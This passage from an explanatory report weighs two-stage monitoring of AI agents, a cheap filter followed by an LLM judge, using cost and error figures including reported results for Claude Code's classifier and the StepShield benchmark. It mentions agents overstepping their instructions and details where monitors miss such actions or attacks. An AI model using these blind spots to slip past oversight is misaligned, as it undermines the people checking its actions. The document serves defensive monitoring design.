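| 0.1 | 40 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 19 | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 27.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 41.7% |

Counting each of the nine scenarios once gives a limit of 29.9%. Leong first counted too many scenarios because one setting in the test design turned out to have no effect, so the 36 listed scenarios were really 12, each included three times.

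A confidence limit also accounts only for chance variation, not for innocent cases unlike those in the test, such as the audit-style records that Rahman and Kim's copy of the same filter rejected.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A company can reduce the cost of an LLM judge by having a cheap filter choose which cases the judge examines. If an alert requires both stages to flag a case, the overall detection rate is

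d = d₁ × d₂,

where d₁ is the filter's detection rate and d₂ is the judge's detection rate for the attacks it receives. False-positive rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose the filter flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 10% of the 9,900 innocent sessions. The judge then examines 1,085 sessions instead of 10,000, which means 89% fewer calls. If the judge flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the innocent sessions it receives, the company gets about 90 true alerts and 10 false ones. A better judge could not recover the five attacks that the filter missed. If the filter flags only 40% of plainly worded attacks, such as the false account number, the overall detection rate for those attacks cannot exceed 40%, however good the judge is.

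Claude Code's classifier shows how reducing false alarms can mean missing more real problems. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls. The first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and the full two-stage system reduced it to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* adds that the full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. In the earlier example of 500 agents that make a million calls a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would still block 4,000 harmless calls.

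*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a riskier design in which the first stage can raise an alert by itself. This stage compares each step of a programming agent's work with 847 text patterns, decides the clear cases and sends only uncertain ones to the judge. The test had 108 runs in which the agent did something unauthorised and 108 clean ones.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Model cost per 1,000 steps |
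|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | $0 |
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | $0.30 |
| Patterns, then the same judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | $0.08 |
| Judge, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | $0.40 |

The combination cost 74% less than the judge, but both of its error rates were higher. At an average of 12.7 steps per run, it would save about $28 a day on 10,000 daily runs. If 1% of those runs were attacked, it would raise over 3,800 more false alerts a day than the judge and miss about 20 more of the 100 attacks. Reviewing the extra false alerts would cost far more than the company saved.

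Many of the patterns' correct detections were no more useful than false alarms. On average, the patterns raised an alert five steps before the agent's first unauthorised action. Only 23% of their detections came within three steps after that action, which is about what random timing would achieve. For the GPT-4.1-mini judge, the figure was 89%.

A more expensive judge could save money overall. At 1% prevalence, the o4-mini judge would have a precision of about 50%, compared with about 15% for the GPT-4.1-mini judge, even though o4-mini detects fewer attacks. This comparison is uncertain because o4-mini's false-positive rate of 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 runs. False-positive rates also varied greatly with the test data. The GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs on a larger set built from the same templates as the text patterns, though Felicia and colleagues consider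 those runs unusually hard for the judge.

To find out what a cheap filter misses, the company can send the judge a random sample of the sessions that the filter passed. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a 1% sample adds only 89 judge calls a day. The sample will include a missed attack about every two days if the filter misses 60 a day, but only about every 20 days if it misses five a day. For the most damaging actions, the company can skip the filter and have the judge examine every payment to an account the company has never paid before.
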